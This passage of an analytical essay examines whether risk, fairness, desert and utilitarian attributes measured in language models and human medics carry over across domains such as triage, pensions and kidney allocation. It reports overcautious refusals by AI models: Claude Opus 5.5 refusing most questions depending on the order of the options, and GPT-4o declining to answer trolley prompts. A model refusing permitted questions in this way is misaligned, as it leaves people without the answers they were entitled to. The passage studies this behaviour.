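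To test realistic domains, Mikaelson and colleagues wrote thirteen short scenarios. Six concern human affairs, including medicine, farming and a pension fund, and seven concern an AI system's own resources or standing. Because the bets differ in size and spread, they first measured how each model responds to bare numbers and subtracted this baseline. They expressed certainty equivalents on a scale from 0 (the bet's worse outcome) to 1 (its better outcome), where 0.5 is risk neutral.

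Sonnet 5 did not shift measurably from its baseline in any scenario. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro shifted only in the pension fund scenario, where they became more cautious. Opus 5 became more cautious in nine of the thirteen scenarios. Its largest shift was 0.44, in a scenario where an AI system may make either 10 or 80 of every 100 decisions without human review. On that range, 0.44 corresponds to about 31 decisions.

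This last shift probably does not reflect an attitude to risk. In one run, Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 14 independent decisions over the bet, which had a mean of 45, and explained that autonomy was not something it should maximize. If that was the real reason, the model placed little value on autonomy, and its attitude to risk hardly affected the choice. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate risk attitude from the value of extra units.

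The medical scenario has a similar weakness. A policymaker must recommend one of two drugs. Patients who take the first live 8.5 more years on average. Of those who take the second, half live 15 more years on average and half live 2. Over thousands of patients, the second drug also gives an average very close to 8.5 years, so the policymaker faces almost no risk in the total. The choice is between equal and unequal outcomes, as it was in the field hospital. It is therefore a mistake to treat the scenario as a bet, and a model that picks the first drug because its outcomes are more equal will look risk averse.

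The team summarizes each model in a risk profile with three parts. The first is the model's average position relative to neutrality, and the second is whether it switches to the sure amount suddenly or gradually as that amount rises. The third, domain sensitivity, has two meanings in the paper. One is movement away from the baseline, which is high for Opus 5. The other is the share of clear departures from neutrality that go against the model's usual direction, which is zero for every model. Opus 5 is much more cautious in some domains than in others, but it doesn't clearly become risk-seeking in any of them.

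### A general attitude or a single procedure

Mikaelson and colleagues think that newer models are consistent because they calculate each option's expected value, or mean payoff, and choose the higher one. Several results support this. Earlier models were closer to risk-neutral when they saw all the sure amounts together or wrote out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier. Older models usually got the arithmetic right too, but more often chose based on the story instead. Among answers that followed expected value, the share that did not engage with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Written explanations may not show what drives a choice, but the choices changed in the same direction.

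Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found much the same in 20 models. The choices of leading reasoning models correlated between 0.86 and 1 with those of a hypothetical chooser who maximizes expected payoff, and the order and framing of the options made little difference. For leading conversational models, the correlations were below 0.5. Comparisons within families of open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was the key difference, but the study used only three basic pairs of gambles.

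In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) made twelve models answer with a single token, so they could not write out a calculation. All twelve were risk averse, as we would expect if writing out calculations makes models risk neutral. But they were choosing between investment portfolios, and investment is also where GPT-5.6 Sol becomes cautious when it has room to reason, so the investment setting may explain part of the result.

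If "risk neutral" only describes a pattern of choices, a model that maximizes expected value everywhere has a domain-general risk attitude, however it arrives at those choices. But the mechanism matters for predicting new cases. Maximizing expected value requires odds and payoffs, which neither the field-hospital scenario nor the tasks of Sun and colleagues provide, and the models differed from one another on the latter. Because the two studies have no model in common, they don't show whether a model that is neutral on every token bet would also fall in the middle on triage.

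The procedure also depends on whether the model averages annual returns or final wealth. In the pension scenario, one fund returns either 12% or 2% a year for ten years, with even odds. The mean return is 7%, which the benchmark treats as the neutral point. But a dollar grows to either $3.11 or $1.22, with a mean of $2.16, and a safe fund would have to return about 8% a year to match that mean. A manager who maximizes expected final wealth would therefore turn down a certain 7.5% and be classified as risk-seeking. Some models, mostly newer ones, calculated with compound growth.

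Stable choices are not good evidence of an attitude either. In scenarios with a stated rule that a low outcome would trigger a fixed consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, models' answers could be far from risk neutral and still barely change when the team reworded the prompt. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that any single clear rule produces stable choices. If so, the rule would hide any dispositions the models have, much as a hospital protocol hides those of medics.

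A shared procedure seems to better describe how the newest models respond to bets with stated odds. The caution about large sums and pensions shows that something else also influences their choices, and gives some reason to expect other departures from the procedure where the stakes are high.

### When consistency is a fault

Consistency makes a model easier to test, because its choices in a few low-stakes bets then predict its choices elsewhere. But a financial adviser who treated every sum like tokens would be making a serious mistake. A family with $20,000 in savings would be foolish to swap it for an even chance of $41,000 or nothing, even though the bet has the higher mean. An emergency planner who makes hundreds of small, independent purchases has much better reason to go by the mean, since gains and losses will roughly cancel out.

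The beneficiary results raise the same concern. The prompt asked models to estimate what the person they were acting for would prefer, and most people are somewhat risk averse. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer for a person as for itself. That makes it predictable, but suggests it may not match a particular medic's caution.

Differences in caution between domains are an improvement only if they have a relevant cause. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many of the questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis, and its refusals in the autonomy scenario depended on the order of the options, which is not a reason for caution in any domain. It refused 89% of the time when the bet came first and 1% when the sure option came first.

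## Fairness, desert and favouring one's own group

Two medics who both aim to be fair can still disagree about who should get the last ventilator, because "fairness" covers several principles that can conflict. Suppose three patients need it. Ana arrived first, Ben is the sickest, and Carla caught her infection while nursing other patients.

| Meaning of fairness | What it requires | Who gets the ventilator |
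|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | The same rule for everyone | Depends on the rule |
| Equal chances | A lottery or, for some people, a queue | Anyone by lottery, Ana by queue |
| Priority to the worst off | Help for whoever has least | Ben, if the sickest is worst off |
| Reciprocity | A return for past service or sacrifice | Carla |
| Equal payoffs | The same result for everyone | Nobody, since one ventilator cannot serve three |
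| Impartiality | No favours for friends or relatives | Depends on the rule |

Equal treatment and impartiality only rule out certain reasons for choosing one patient over another, so a medic with one ventilator needs a further principle to decide who gets it. Giving every patient the same outcome would mean leaving the ventilator unused, which hardly anyone would call fair in this case.

The other principles are also open to interpretation. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, assess eight principles for allocating organs, vaccines and intensive care beds. Some doctors defend the queue as a "natural lottery", but Persad's team objects that wealthy and well-connected people hear about treatments sooner and travel faster. "Worst off" can mean the sickest person now or the person who has lived the fewest years, so it could favour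 either Ana, who is 20, or Ben, who is 70. Many people describe reciprocity as desert, so a medic who chooses Carla could count as fair on one test and as high in moral desert on another.

### One principle or many

Michael Walzer argues in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that the meaning of each social good to the people who share it determines how they should distribute it. On this view, medical care should go to those who need it and public honours to those who deserve them, and neither should be for sale.

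In *Local Justice*, the political theorist Jon Elster compares how institutions choose transplant patients, students, army recruits and workers to lay off. *Jon Elster und das Problem lokaler Gerechtigkeit* (Pies and Viebranz, 2007) lists equality, waiting time, status, need, efficiency and desert among Elster's principles. After some wars, for instance, armies sent decorated soldiers home first. In his review of *Local Justice*, Alvin Roth (1993) notes that this variety has not yielded a concise set of organizing principles.

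However, this evidence concerns institutions, and the stated aim of Elster's chapter *Justice and the allocation of scarce resources* (1993) is to describe and explain their practices. A transplant committee and a draft board may follow different rules even if the people who would argue most strongly for desert on one would also do so on the other.

Principles also conflict within a single domain. Pies and Viebranz quote Elster's remark that mixed principles are the "virtually exceptionless rule". Cookson and Dolan's *Principles of justice in health care rationing* describes discussion groups on rationing in which members of the public seemed to support a mixture of need, equality and the greatest total benefit. Persad and colleagues likewise conclude that no single principle is enough. Their system combines age, prognosis, the number of lives saved and lotteries. In public health emergencies,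 it also gives priority to people who can save others.

Vaccine makers get priority in a pandemic because they can save many other people, so a single aim of saving lives could explain both the emergency rule and the ordinary one. Equal concern for everyone might similarly justify allocating hospital care by need, using a lottery for military service, and even letting parents favour their own children, since children usually do better when particular adults are responsible for them. The philosopher Stuart Hampshire argues in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values that the common core is narrower, because people in most cultures and periods value fair procedures for settling conflicts but differ on how to distribute goods.

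Both arguments are plausible, but neither helps much with transferring a score from one domain to another. Two medics could share Hampshire's commitment to fair procedures and still rank Ana, Ben and Carla differently. To predict their choices, an engineer would have to know how each medic applies the principle in each domain.

### Two attributes opposed by definition

Under Hu and colleagues' definition, a fair decision-maker does not value anyone more for their "prior actions". Moral desert means rewarding or punishing people for those actions, so a medic who acts on it is unfair by definition.

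The steering prompts overlap in the same way. The prompt for low fairness instructs the model to favour people it considers significant or useful, people it has a good relationship with, members of its own group, people of high status, and patients who were "injured while being virtuous or innocent". The prompt for high moral desert also instructs the model to favour blameless patients. High moral desert therefore implies low fairness, but not the reverse, because a medic who favours her friends and ignores merit is low on both attributes.

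This overlap would produce a correlation even if the attributes had no psychological connection. Suppose that a fairness test gives equal weight to the five kinds of favouritism in the prompt, and that these vary equally among medics and are unrelated to one another. Then

correlation(fairness, moral desert) = −1/√5 ≈ −0.45

This comes entirely from the scoring, but a researcher might mistake it for a finding about medics. Removing prior actions from the definition of fairness would fix the problem.

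The definition also conflicts with ordinary usage. A medic who treats an innocent victim before the attacker may well consider this fair. If she asks for a "fair" assistant and an engineer applies the high-fairness prompt, the model will ignore the difference between victim and attacker, which is the one she cares about most.

One of the works that Hu's team cites for fairness concerns something else again. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt model people who dislike unequal payoffs. For a person with payoff x,

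utility = x − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which others are behind)

Here α measures how much the person dislikes having less than others, and β how much they dislike having more. Suppose one person proposes to keep $8 of $10 and give the other $2, and both get nothing if the second person refuses. Accepting is worth 2 − 6α to the second person, who should refuse if α is above one third.

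This theory compares a person's own payoff with other people's, but a medic in triage divides treatment between other people. Suppose health runs from 0 to 100, the medic is at 100, and she can leave two patients at 50 each or at 90 and 10. The patients are behind her by an average of 50 either way, so the theory predicts she will be indifferent between the two outcomes. A medic who objects to the second outcome cares about the gap between the two patients, which the formula omits.

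### The robber and the clerk

In the ambulance scenario, the technician can take either the robber already on board or the equally injured clerk. The dataset scores this choice only on continuing care, although several other considerations are relevant.

| Consideration | Patient it favours |
|---|---|
| Staying with the current patient | Robber |
| First come, first served | Robber |
| Avoiding the delay of unloading | Robber |
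| Moral desert or merit focus | Clerk |
| Loyalty to a neighbour | Clerk, if the technician knows them |
| Priority to the sickest | Neither |
| Fairness as the dataset defines it | Neither, though it excludes the robbery as a reason |

Persad and colleagues note that first come, first served protects existing relationships between doctors and patients, and spares doctors from withdrawing treatment to give it to a new arrival. A high score for continuing care could therefore reflect a belief in first come, first served. In Hu and colleagues' study, the steered model's output justified keeping the robber by a duty to treat everyone, which would fit high fairness just as well. The output also included calling a second ambulance for the clerk, which was not an option in the scenario.

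Researchers could separate continuing care from desert by adding a version in which the clerk is already loaded and the robber is inside. Let s_R be the probability that a technician stays with the robber when the robber is loaded, and s_C the probability that the technician stays with the clerk when the clerk is loaded. Then

continuing care = ½(s_C + s_R)

moral desert = ½(s_C − s_R)

One technician might stay with whoever is loaded 40% of the time, which gives scores of 0.4 and 0. Another might stay with the robber 40% of the time but always stay with the clerk, which gives 0.7 and 0.3. The original scenario cannot distinguish between them. The technician works in a rural community and may know the clerk, so another version should be set far from home.

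Both versions would still treat moral desert and merit focus as one attribute, although McVay and colleagues limit merit focus to responsibility for the situation. Researchers could separate the two by describing two people injured in a car crash that neither caused, one of whom has an old robbery conviction. Merit focus would give a medic no reason to prefer either patient, but a broad belief in moral desert might.

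### Enemies, comrades and relatives

Under Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention (1949), only urgent medical reasons may determine the order in which medics treat the wounded, including enemy soldiers. A medic breaks this rule if she treats a lightly wounded comrade before a badly wounded enemy, whether she acts out of loyalty or because the enemy started the firefight. Engineers who align a model with a medic high in affiliation focus or merit focus could therefore reproduce a breach of the law. DARPA's programme looks for decisions on which competent people disagree, but the Convention already determines who should be treated first when one patient's need is clearly more urgent.

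Armies have also favoured their own soldiers for reasons other than loyalty. Persad and colleagues describe how, in the 1940s, an expert committee gave scarce penicillin to American soldiers before civilians. The committee considered how well the drug was likely to work and how quickly the patient could return to duty. A medic might likewise put her own unit first to get soldiers back to duty, but that motive would give her no reason to favour a comrade who could never fight again.

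Everyday norms are very different. People expect parents to feed their own children before the neighbours', and would think badly of a father who drew lots to decide whether to pull his own child or someone else's from a river. Most people also accept some favouritism towards friends, as long as the person showing it uses their own time and money.

So a medic could be loyal to her family and have an affiliation focus of zero because she follows the Convention. To compare the two, researchers could measure how much more urgent a stranger's injuries must be before she treats the stranger ahead of a comrade, and how much greater a stranger's need must be before she lends money to the stranger instead of her cousin. But medics who follow the Convention would all give nearly the same answer to the first question, which would hide any link. It would be better to ask about choices the Convention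 leaves open, such as which wounded people she visits on her day off.

Even then, the link would depend on why she favours her unit. She may be fond of particular people in it, or she may identify with the group. A probe could make her choose between a soldier from her unit whom she has never met and a civilian friend. If she chooses the friend, affection probably matters more to her, which gives some reason to expect her to favour friends and relatives at home. If she chooses the soldier, it would make more sense to look for similar behaviour towards her football club or home town. Affiliation focus refers only to the medic's military unit, so a score on it is weak evidence of how she treats her family.

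### Consistency across games and interviews

Experimental economists have tested whether people who act fairly in one game also do so in others. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, had the same people play four games. They estimated each person's α and β, which in Fehr and Schmidt's theory measure aversion to having less than others and to having more, and used them to predict the person's other choices. The theory predicted the group's behaviour fairly well, but individuals' behaviour less well. Motives that the theory treats as one preference were only weakly correlated within people.

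A theory can predict a group's total correctly and still be wrong about its members, because different people can produce the same total. Suppose a theory predicts that 40% of players will cooperate, and 40% do. If its predictions for individual players are unrelated to what they do, only 16% of all players will be people it correctly expected to cooperate. Such a theory could be good enough for an engineer who wants a model to match a group of medics, but not for one who wants to match a particular medic.

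Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) found more consistency in *Humans display a 'cooperative phenotype' that is domain general and temporally stable*. Among more than 1,400 people, those who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in others, to describe themselves as helpful and to put effort into helping outside the games. The correlations were about as strong when people made the decisions an average of 124 days apart. But cooperation was unrelated to willingness to punish those who broke a norm.

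The two studies are compatible, because people can be willing to pay for others' benefit without holding any particular view of inequality. The lack of a link with punishment also suggests that a generous medic may still give weight to moral desert, since giving a robber lower priority is partly a way of punishing him. However, none of these games closely resembles triage. The players were mostly deciding how much of their own money to give up, whereas a medic can be fair or unfair between two patients without losing anything herself.

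In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about kidney allocation. They asked which facts about patients should matter, then had participants choose between pairs of patients. Some participants counted smoking or drinking against a patient because it might damage the new kidney, and others because they held the patient accountable for what had happened. Only the second reason is about desert. A doctor's assurance that the patient had stopped for good should therefore change the minds of the first group much more than the second.

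Participants also disagreed about criminal records. Some wanted to count serious violent crimes, while others thought them medically irrelevant, too far in the past, or a reflection of bias in the justice system. One participant held past drinking and smoking against patients who had known the risk, but thought it unfair to count past crimes. Another counted both. The first seems closer to merit focus and the second to moral desert in general. If so, a person can have one attribute without the other, even within kidney allocation. But each participant was interviewed only once, so these views may not be stable.

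Four of the 20 participants in Keswani and colleagues' study changed their opinions during the interview. The cases the paper describes concerned dependants and working hours, so they are not direct evidence that beliefs about desert are unstable. The researchers had also chosen two of the three pairs of patients because many people in an earlier study had changed their answers to them. Perhaps more important for measurement, participants gave different reasons for favouring the patient who had waited longest. Some thought this patient's need was more urgent, some pointed to the years of suffering on dialysis, and some simply thought it was fair. A probe that recorded only the choice would miss these differences.

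### From responsibility to allocation in language models

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested whether language models act on their judgements of responsibility. It compared the answers of 12 models, seven of them run both with and without extended reasoning, with those of people in an earlier study. In each scenario, two patients need the same kidney, and only patient B has a harmful habit, such as smoking. On a five-point scale, the models rated B's responsibility for the habit at 4.43 on average, and people rated it at 4.42.

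The models and people differed sharply about who should get the kidney. In these scenarios, B has stopped the habit, is unlikely to relapse and has the same prospects as A, but 67.6% of people gave the kidney to A and 3.2% gave it to B, while the rest chose at random. The models chose at random 82.6% of the time. They also rated deciding on the basis of B's habit as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9. An engineer who measured desert only by asking about responsibility for the habit would therefore find that the models matched people almost perfectly, but the resulting system would allocate kidneys quite differently.

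In the study by Hosseini's team, B's responsibility seems to affect the models' choices, but usually too little to outweigh their preference for a lottery. When B had known about the danger, the models rated B's responsibility for the kidney failure at 5.07 out of 7 and gave the kidney to A 24.2% of the time. When B had no easy way of knowing, these figures fell to 2.08 and 7.5%. The results therefore support a weaker claim than the team's conclusion that the models overwhelmingly refuse to let responsibility influence allocation.

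The models' preference for a lottery also depends on the case and on how the questions are asked. Random choices fell from 83% to 64% when the team asked each question in a fresh conversation. An earlier study by Dickerson and colleagues found that models rarely flipped a coin when patients differed in age, health or number of dependants. Models may therefore accept these differences as reasons to choose but treat past conduct as a poor reason.

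Changing the treatment strongly affected a few models' choices. Without extended reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 always chose at random when a smoker and a non-smoker needed a kidney or a lung cancer treatment, but it favoured the non-smoker 85% of the time for a hip replacement. In the hip scenario, smoking raised the risk of infection after surgery but did not cause the disease. An engineer who tested only hip replacements might have labelled the model high in moral desert, when it was probably responding to the infection risk.

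## Utilitarianism in sacrificial dilemmas, disaster triage and everyday life

A medic who ignores both friendship and what patients deserve may simply be trying to save as many patients as she can. Researchers often call this utilitarian, but utilitarianism as a moral theory is far more demanding. Classical utilitarianism, which Jeremy Bentham introduced in the 18th century, holds that people should always do whatever produces the greatest total well-being, counting everyone's well-being equally. A consistent utilitarian would save two children she didn't know rather than her own child, and would kill an innocent person, if that led to more well-being overall.

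Few people come close to this, so psychologists measure utilitarianism as a matter of degree. For triage, Hu and colleagues define it as prioritizing the greatest net benefit for a group. They expect high scorers to try to save the most people, even if this means withholding care from patients it is unlikely to help. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) argue that utilitarianism involves more than trying to save the most people, because almost everyone thinks that saving more lives is better than saving fewer, other things being equal. Hu's team cites this paper as a source for the attribute, but the triage definition keeps mainly the part that most people already accept.

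### Harming some people and caring about everyone

Kahane and colleagues separate two ways in which utilitarians depart from ordinary morality. One is instrumental harm, the willingness to harm some people for the greater good. The other is impartial beneficence, equal concern for everyone's welfare, even at a high cost to oneself. Their questionnaire, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, has nine statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Four concern instrumental harm, such as torturing an innocent person to find a bomb that would kill hundreds. Five concern impartial beneficence, such as a duty to give one of your kidneys to someone who needs it.

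The two scores correlated at only 0.04 among 960 online volunteers and 0.14 among another 282. Short questionnaires can make a correlation look weaker than it is, but even if both scores had a reliability of only 0.7, the true correlation in the second group would be just 0.2. The two scores also correlated differently with other measures in that group.

| Measure | Instrumental harm | Impartial beneficence |
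|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic traits | 0.30 | −0.09 |
| Empathic concern | −0.16 | 0.33 |
| Identification with all humanity | −0.19 | 0.33 |
| Size of a hypothetical donation | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Approval of sacrificing one person to save more | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Disapproval of putting oneself or one's country first | 0.07 | 0.50 |

The fifth row comes from sacrificial dilemmas. In the best known, the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger into its path. Psychologists have often counted approval of the push as utilitarian. But people who approve may care a great deal about the five, or they may just be less troubled by harming the one. The second possibility would help explain why approval is linked with psychopathic traits.

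People high in impartial beneficence also approved of the sacrifice more, so the dilemmas do not measure instrumental harm alone. The correlations with instrumental harm (0.32) and impartial beneficence (0.21) did not differ significantly. This puzzled Kahane and colleagues, who had found no link with impartial beneficence in earlier work. They suggest that the wording may have mattered, because this time the questions were about what someone called Adam should do rather than what "you" should do.

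In a third group, of 81 graduate students and academics in moral philosophy, the two scores correlated 0.75. The researchers deliberately recruited from institutes that lean towards utilitarianism and others that lean against it, which probably raised the correlation by leaving out some people with intermediate views. The gap is still very large and suggests that the two dimensions become correlated when people adopt or reject utilitarianism as a theory. Medics are presumably more like the volunteers, so one "utilitarianism" score for a medic could combine two nearly unrelated tendencies.

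### Process dissociation

In *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, Conway and Gawronski (2013) tried to separate concern for outcomes from aversion to causing harm, which they call a deontological inclination. (Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results.) They adapted the process dissociation procedure from memory research. Their version uses pairs of dilemmas that differ in what the harm would achieve.

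Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020), in *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, explain the method with one such pair. A driver can avoid a mother and her child only by swerving into an old woman. Concern for outcomes favours swerving, but aversion to harm counts against it, so psychologists call this version incongruent. In the congruent version, a group of children replaces the old woman, so both considerations count against swerving.

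Let U be the probability that a person decides by outcomes. When she does not, let D be the probability that she rejects the harm regardless of outcomes. If neither happens, she accepts the harm. This gives

P(reject harm, congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D

P(reject harm, incongruent) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives U, and the second then gives D:

U = P(reject harm, congruent) − P(reject harm, incongruent)

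D = P(reject harm, incongruent) / (1 − U)

Suppose two medics each answer ten dilemmas of each kind.

| | Rejects harm, congruent | Rejects harm, incongruent | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First medic | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Second medic | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.44 |

Both medics give the "utilitarian" answer in six of the ten incongruent dilemmas, the only kind most studies use. The first cares strongly about outcomes and strongly dislikes causing harm. The second cares much less about outcomes and is much less averse to causing harm, accepting it half the time even when it makes things worse.

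Conway and Gawronski found that giving people a second mental task lowered U but not D, and that making them feel more empathy raised D but not U. Friesdorf, Conway and Gawronski (2015) combined 40 studies in *Gender differences in responses to moral dilemmas* and found that women scored 0.57 standard deviations higher than men on D, while men scored only 0.10 higher on U. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen woman has a higher D than a randomly chosen man about 66% of the time, but a man has a higher U than a woman only about 53% of the time. Men's greater willingness to approve of sacrifice therefore seems to come mostly from a weaker aversion to harm.

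These averages are more trustworthy than scores for individuals. Kunnari, Sundvall and Laakasuo (2020), in *Challenges in Process Dissociation Measures for Moral Cognition*, tested 1,010 people and found that the reliability of both scores was well below the usual standards. For example, the gap of 0.40 between the two invented medics' values of U has a standard error of about 0.29 if their answers are independent, so twenty dilemmas each would not reliably tell them apart.

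The formulas also give every dilemma equal weight, although one is about a car accident and another is about killing the young Adolf Hitler. People may disagree about which choice has the better outcome. *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others* describes an incongruent dilemma in which townspeople are hiding from murderous soldiers and someone can smother a crying baby to avoid discovery. In the congruent version, the soldiers would only force the townspeople to do hard labour. A participant who expects many townspeople to die from the labour might smother the baby for utilitarian reasons, but the formula would lower that participant's U.

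Even a perfectly reliable U would not measure impartial beneficence. Kahane and colleagues point out that someone who sacrifices one stranger to save five others gives up nothing of her own and favours nobody close to her. A person who believes in a strong duty to rescue could also have a high U without believing that only well-being matters.

### What triage asks of a medic

Each decision below sets one person's interests against those of one or more others, but they ask very different things of the decider.

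| Decision | How the one person comes to harm | Sacrifice by the decider |
|---|---|---|
| Treat three casualties before one who will probably die anyway | The medic does not treat the injury | None |
| Take a patient off a ventilator to save two others | The doctor ends treatment that keeps the patient alive | None |
| Kill a patient and transplant the organs into five others | The doctor kills the patient | None |
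| Give a kidney to a stranger | The decider accepts surgery and its risks | Large |

Most disaster triage resembles the first row. It involves little instrumental harm, because the medic does not injure anyone, and it does not test whether she would make sacrifices for strangers. It tests impartiality only if she has a tie to one of the casualties, a situation covered by the affiliation focus attribute. A medic could therefore get the highest possible triage score and still refuse to push anyone off a footbridge or give anything to charity.

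The ventilator decision is harder to classify. One useful test is whether the plan would still work if the person came to no harm. The patient's death is a side effect, because the doctor could still use the ventilator for the others if the patient started breathing unaided. Harming the stranger on the footbridge is a means, because the five would die if the stranger bounced off the trolley unhurt without slowing it. In this respect, withdrawing the ventilator is like passing over a patient. But the doctor also acts against someone already in her care, which many doctors find much worse than not starting treatment.

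Ludwig and colleagues give a medical example in which death is a side effect. A doctor's last dose of a drug could cure either one very ill patient or five others at an early stage of the same disease. Most people accept splitting the dose among the five but reject killing a patient for organs, although both choices trade one life for five. In three experiments by Ludwig and colleagues, people showed more aversion to harm and less concern for outcomes when the harm was a means rather than a side effect, and when the decider caused it directly rather than setting off a process that caused it.

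A person's score on the footbridge dilemma will therefore probably understate how often they would choose to save the most people in triage. This would not matter much if everyone's score shifted by the same amount, but some people reject the push only because they object to killing, while others also think the sickest patient should be treated first. The first group would appear much more "utilitarian" in triage than the second, even if both gave the same answer to the footbridge dilemma.

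In a pandemic, a government may have to decide whether to take ventilators away from some patients (instrumental harm) and whether to share medicine with other countries (impartial beneficence). These decisions involve both of Kahane's dimensions. *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (Everett et al., 2021) tested nearly 24,000 people in 22 countries with dilemmas about COVID-19. Participants placed less trust in leaders who endorsed instrumental harm and more in leaders who endorsed impartial beneficence. This is good evidence that the two dimensions are different in a health emergency as well as on a questionnaire. However, the experiment varied the leaders' views, so it does not show whether people's own dilemma scores predict how they would allocate ventilators.

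### When saving the most lives is the rule

In ordinary hospital care, a doctor is not allowed to take a ventilator from a patient who still needs it just because two new arrivals would benefit more. In a disaster, triage protocols usually aim for the most survivors, and until more help arrives, people who are very unlikely to live may receive only comfort care. Military medicine has sometimes given priority to getting soldiers back to duty. Everyday morality lets people care most about their own families. Kahane and colleagues note that the median person in Britain gave £168 a year to charity, whereas many committed donors pledge a tenth of their salary, which would have been about £2,700 for someone on the median salary.

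Choosing to save the most people therefore follows the rules in one domain and may break them in another. A medic who makes this choice in a disaster may be a utilitarian, or she may just be following the rules. On a ward, following the rules would lead her to stay with her own patient.

A simple model shows how badly this could mislead a researcher. Let s be a medic's preference for saving the most lives and r her tendency to follow rules. If both affect her choices equally, and we ignore error, then

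disaster score = s + r

ward score = s − r

If s and r are unrelated among medics,

correlation = (variance of s − variance of r) / (variance of s + variance of r)

When the preference for saving lives (s) and rule-following (r) vary equally across medics, the correlation between their disaster and ward scores is zero. A researcher would probably conclude that medics have separate dispositions in disasters and on wards, although in this model each medic's preference for saving lives is the same in both. If rule-following varies more, the correlation is negative. The average of the two scores is s, so measuring both domains would recover the preference, which can't be identified from either score alone.

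Another way to separate the two is to describe a case where, because of an unusual injury, following the protocol would save two people and departing from it would save three. A medic who mainly wants to save lives should depart from it, unless she worries that exceptions will cause confusion and lead to deaths later. The scenario could rule out this worry by stating that nobody else will have to change their plans.

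Comparisons between occupations face the same difficulty. Public health officials may make more utilitarian choices than ward doctors because people who care about total welfare choose that career, or because the job makes them responsible for a whole population. Soldiers may accept more harm to some people because of their training, their orders or the kind of people who enlist. Kahane and colleagues tested volunteers and philosophers, so their results cannot separate these explanations. Researchers could ask members of all three occupations to make decisions in the same set of roles, such as ward doctor and disaster coordinator. If the groups differed in their usual jobs but made similar choices when they took the same role, the role would be the better explanation.

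### How many survive and how well they live

Saving the most lives is also different from producing the most well-being. Cohn and colleagues use "volume of life" to mean only the number of survivors, whereas quality of life concerns how well those survivors will function afterwards.

In this invented example, a surgical team has time to treat only one of four groups of soldiers. The soldiers in the first three groups will die without surgery.

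| Group | Expected lives saved | Condition if they survive | Back on duty within a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with a head wound, who will die soonest | 0.5 | Severe disability | 0 |
| Three with crushed legs | 2.4 | Loss of a leg | 0 |
| Two with chest wounds | 1.8 | Full recovery after months | 0 |
| Five with minor wounds | 0 | Full recovery | 5 |

A medic who treats the most urgent case first chooses the head wound, while one who gives high weight to volume of life chooses the crushed legs. A medic who gives enough weight to quality of life may prefer to treat the chest wounds, even though this saves fewer people. A commander who needs soldiers immediately would want the minor wounds treated first, although the Geneva Convention's rule on medical urgency would forbid it.

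Cohn and colleagues describe a good outcome as being able to return "to duty or daily life", which combines two aims. A soldier who loses the sight of one eye may live very well at home but never fight again, and one who recovers enough to return to the front may die there within a month. If the probes treat both kinds of recovery as equivalent, a decision-maker could score high on quality of life out of concern for either the patient or the army's strength. Only concern for the patient would be a sensible guide to hospital care. Probes for civilian use should describe how a patient will live and leave out fitness for duty.

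The low end of volume of life also combines different motives. It includes both treating the most severely injured and making decisions based on "immediate, or emotional considerations". One medic may treat the worst-off patient first because she has carefully concluded that this patient has the strongest claim, while another does so because he cannot bear the patient's screams. Both would get the same low score, but there is little reason to expect them to allocate boats in a flood the same way.

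Hu and colleagues' definition of "utilitarianism" does not separate the number of survivors from the benefit to them either. Suppose a medic can save either two people who will each live another three years or one who will live another fifty, and all three will enjoy life equally. Saving the two would save the most people, but saving the one would produce the greatest net benefit. Language models had more trouble matching the targets for utilitarianism and risk aversion than those for protocol focus and continuing care. This ambiguity may partly explain the difference, although the scenarios could also differ in difficulty for other reasons.

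### Utilitarian answers from language models

*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) tested whether a model's apparent utilitarianism persists when the wording changes. Himmelreich gave four older OpenAI models the footbridge dilemma and the original trolley problem, in which someone can pull a lever to divert the trolley from five people towards one. The first prompt named the trolley problem without describing it and asked, "Should I pull the lever?"

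GPT-4o answered yes to this prompt only 14% of the time, and in 69% of cases it refused or gave no clear answer. It answered yes every time when the prompt described the scenario in full, and 99% of the time when asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. The low score therefore came mostly from unwillingness to give advice and was poor evidence of a moral objection. Results also varied for the identical prompt, from 30% yes answers on one day to 14% nine days later. Himmelreich suspects a change in the software around the model, such as its safety filter.

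Approving of pulling the lever does not make a model utilitarian in general. A classical utilitarian would also approve of pushing the stranger off the footbridge, since both acts kill one person and save five, but GPT-4o never endorsed the push under any of the four wordings. Triage is closer to the lever case because the death is a side effect, so the footbridge answers may be of little use in predicting how such a model would prioritize casualties.

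| Answers endorsing the push | Full description, "should I?" | "Is it morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 92% |
| o3-mini | 71% | 53% |

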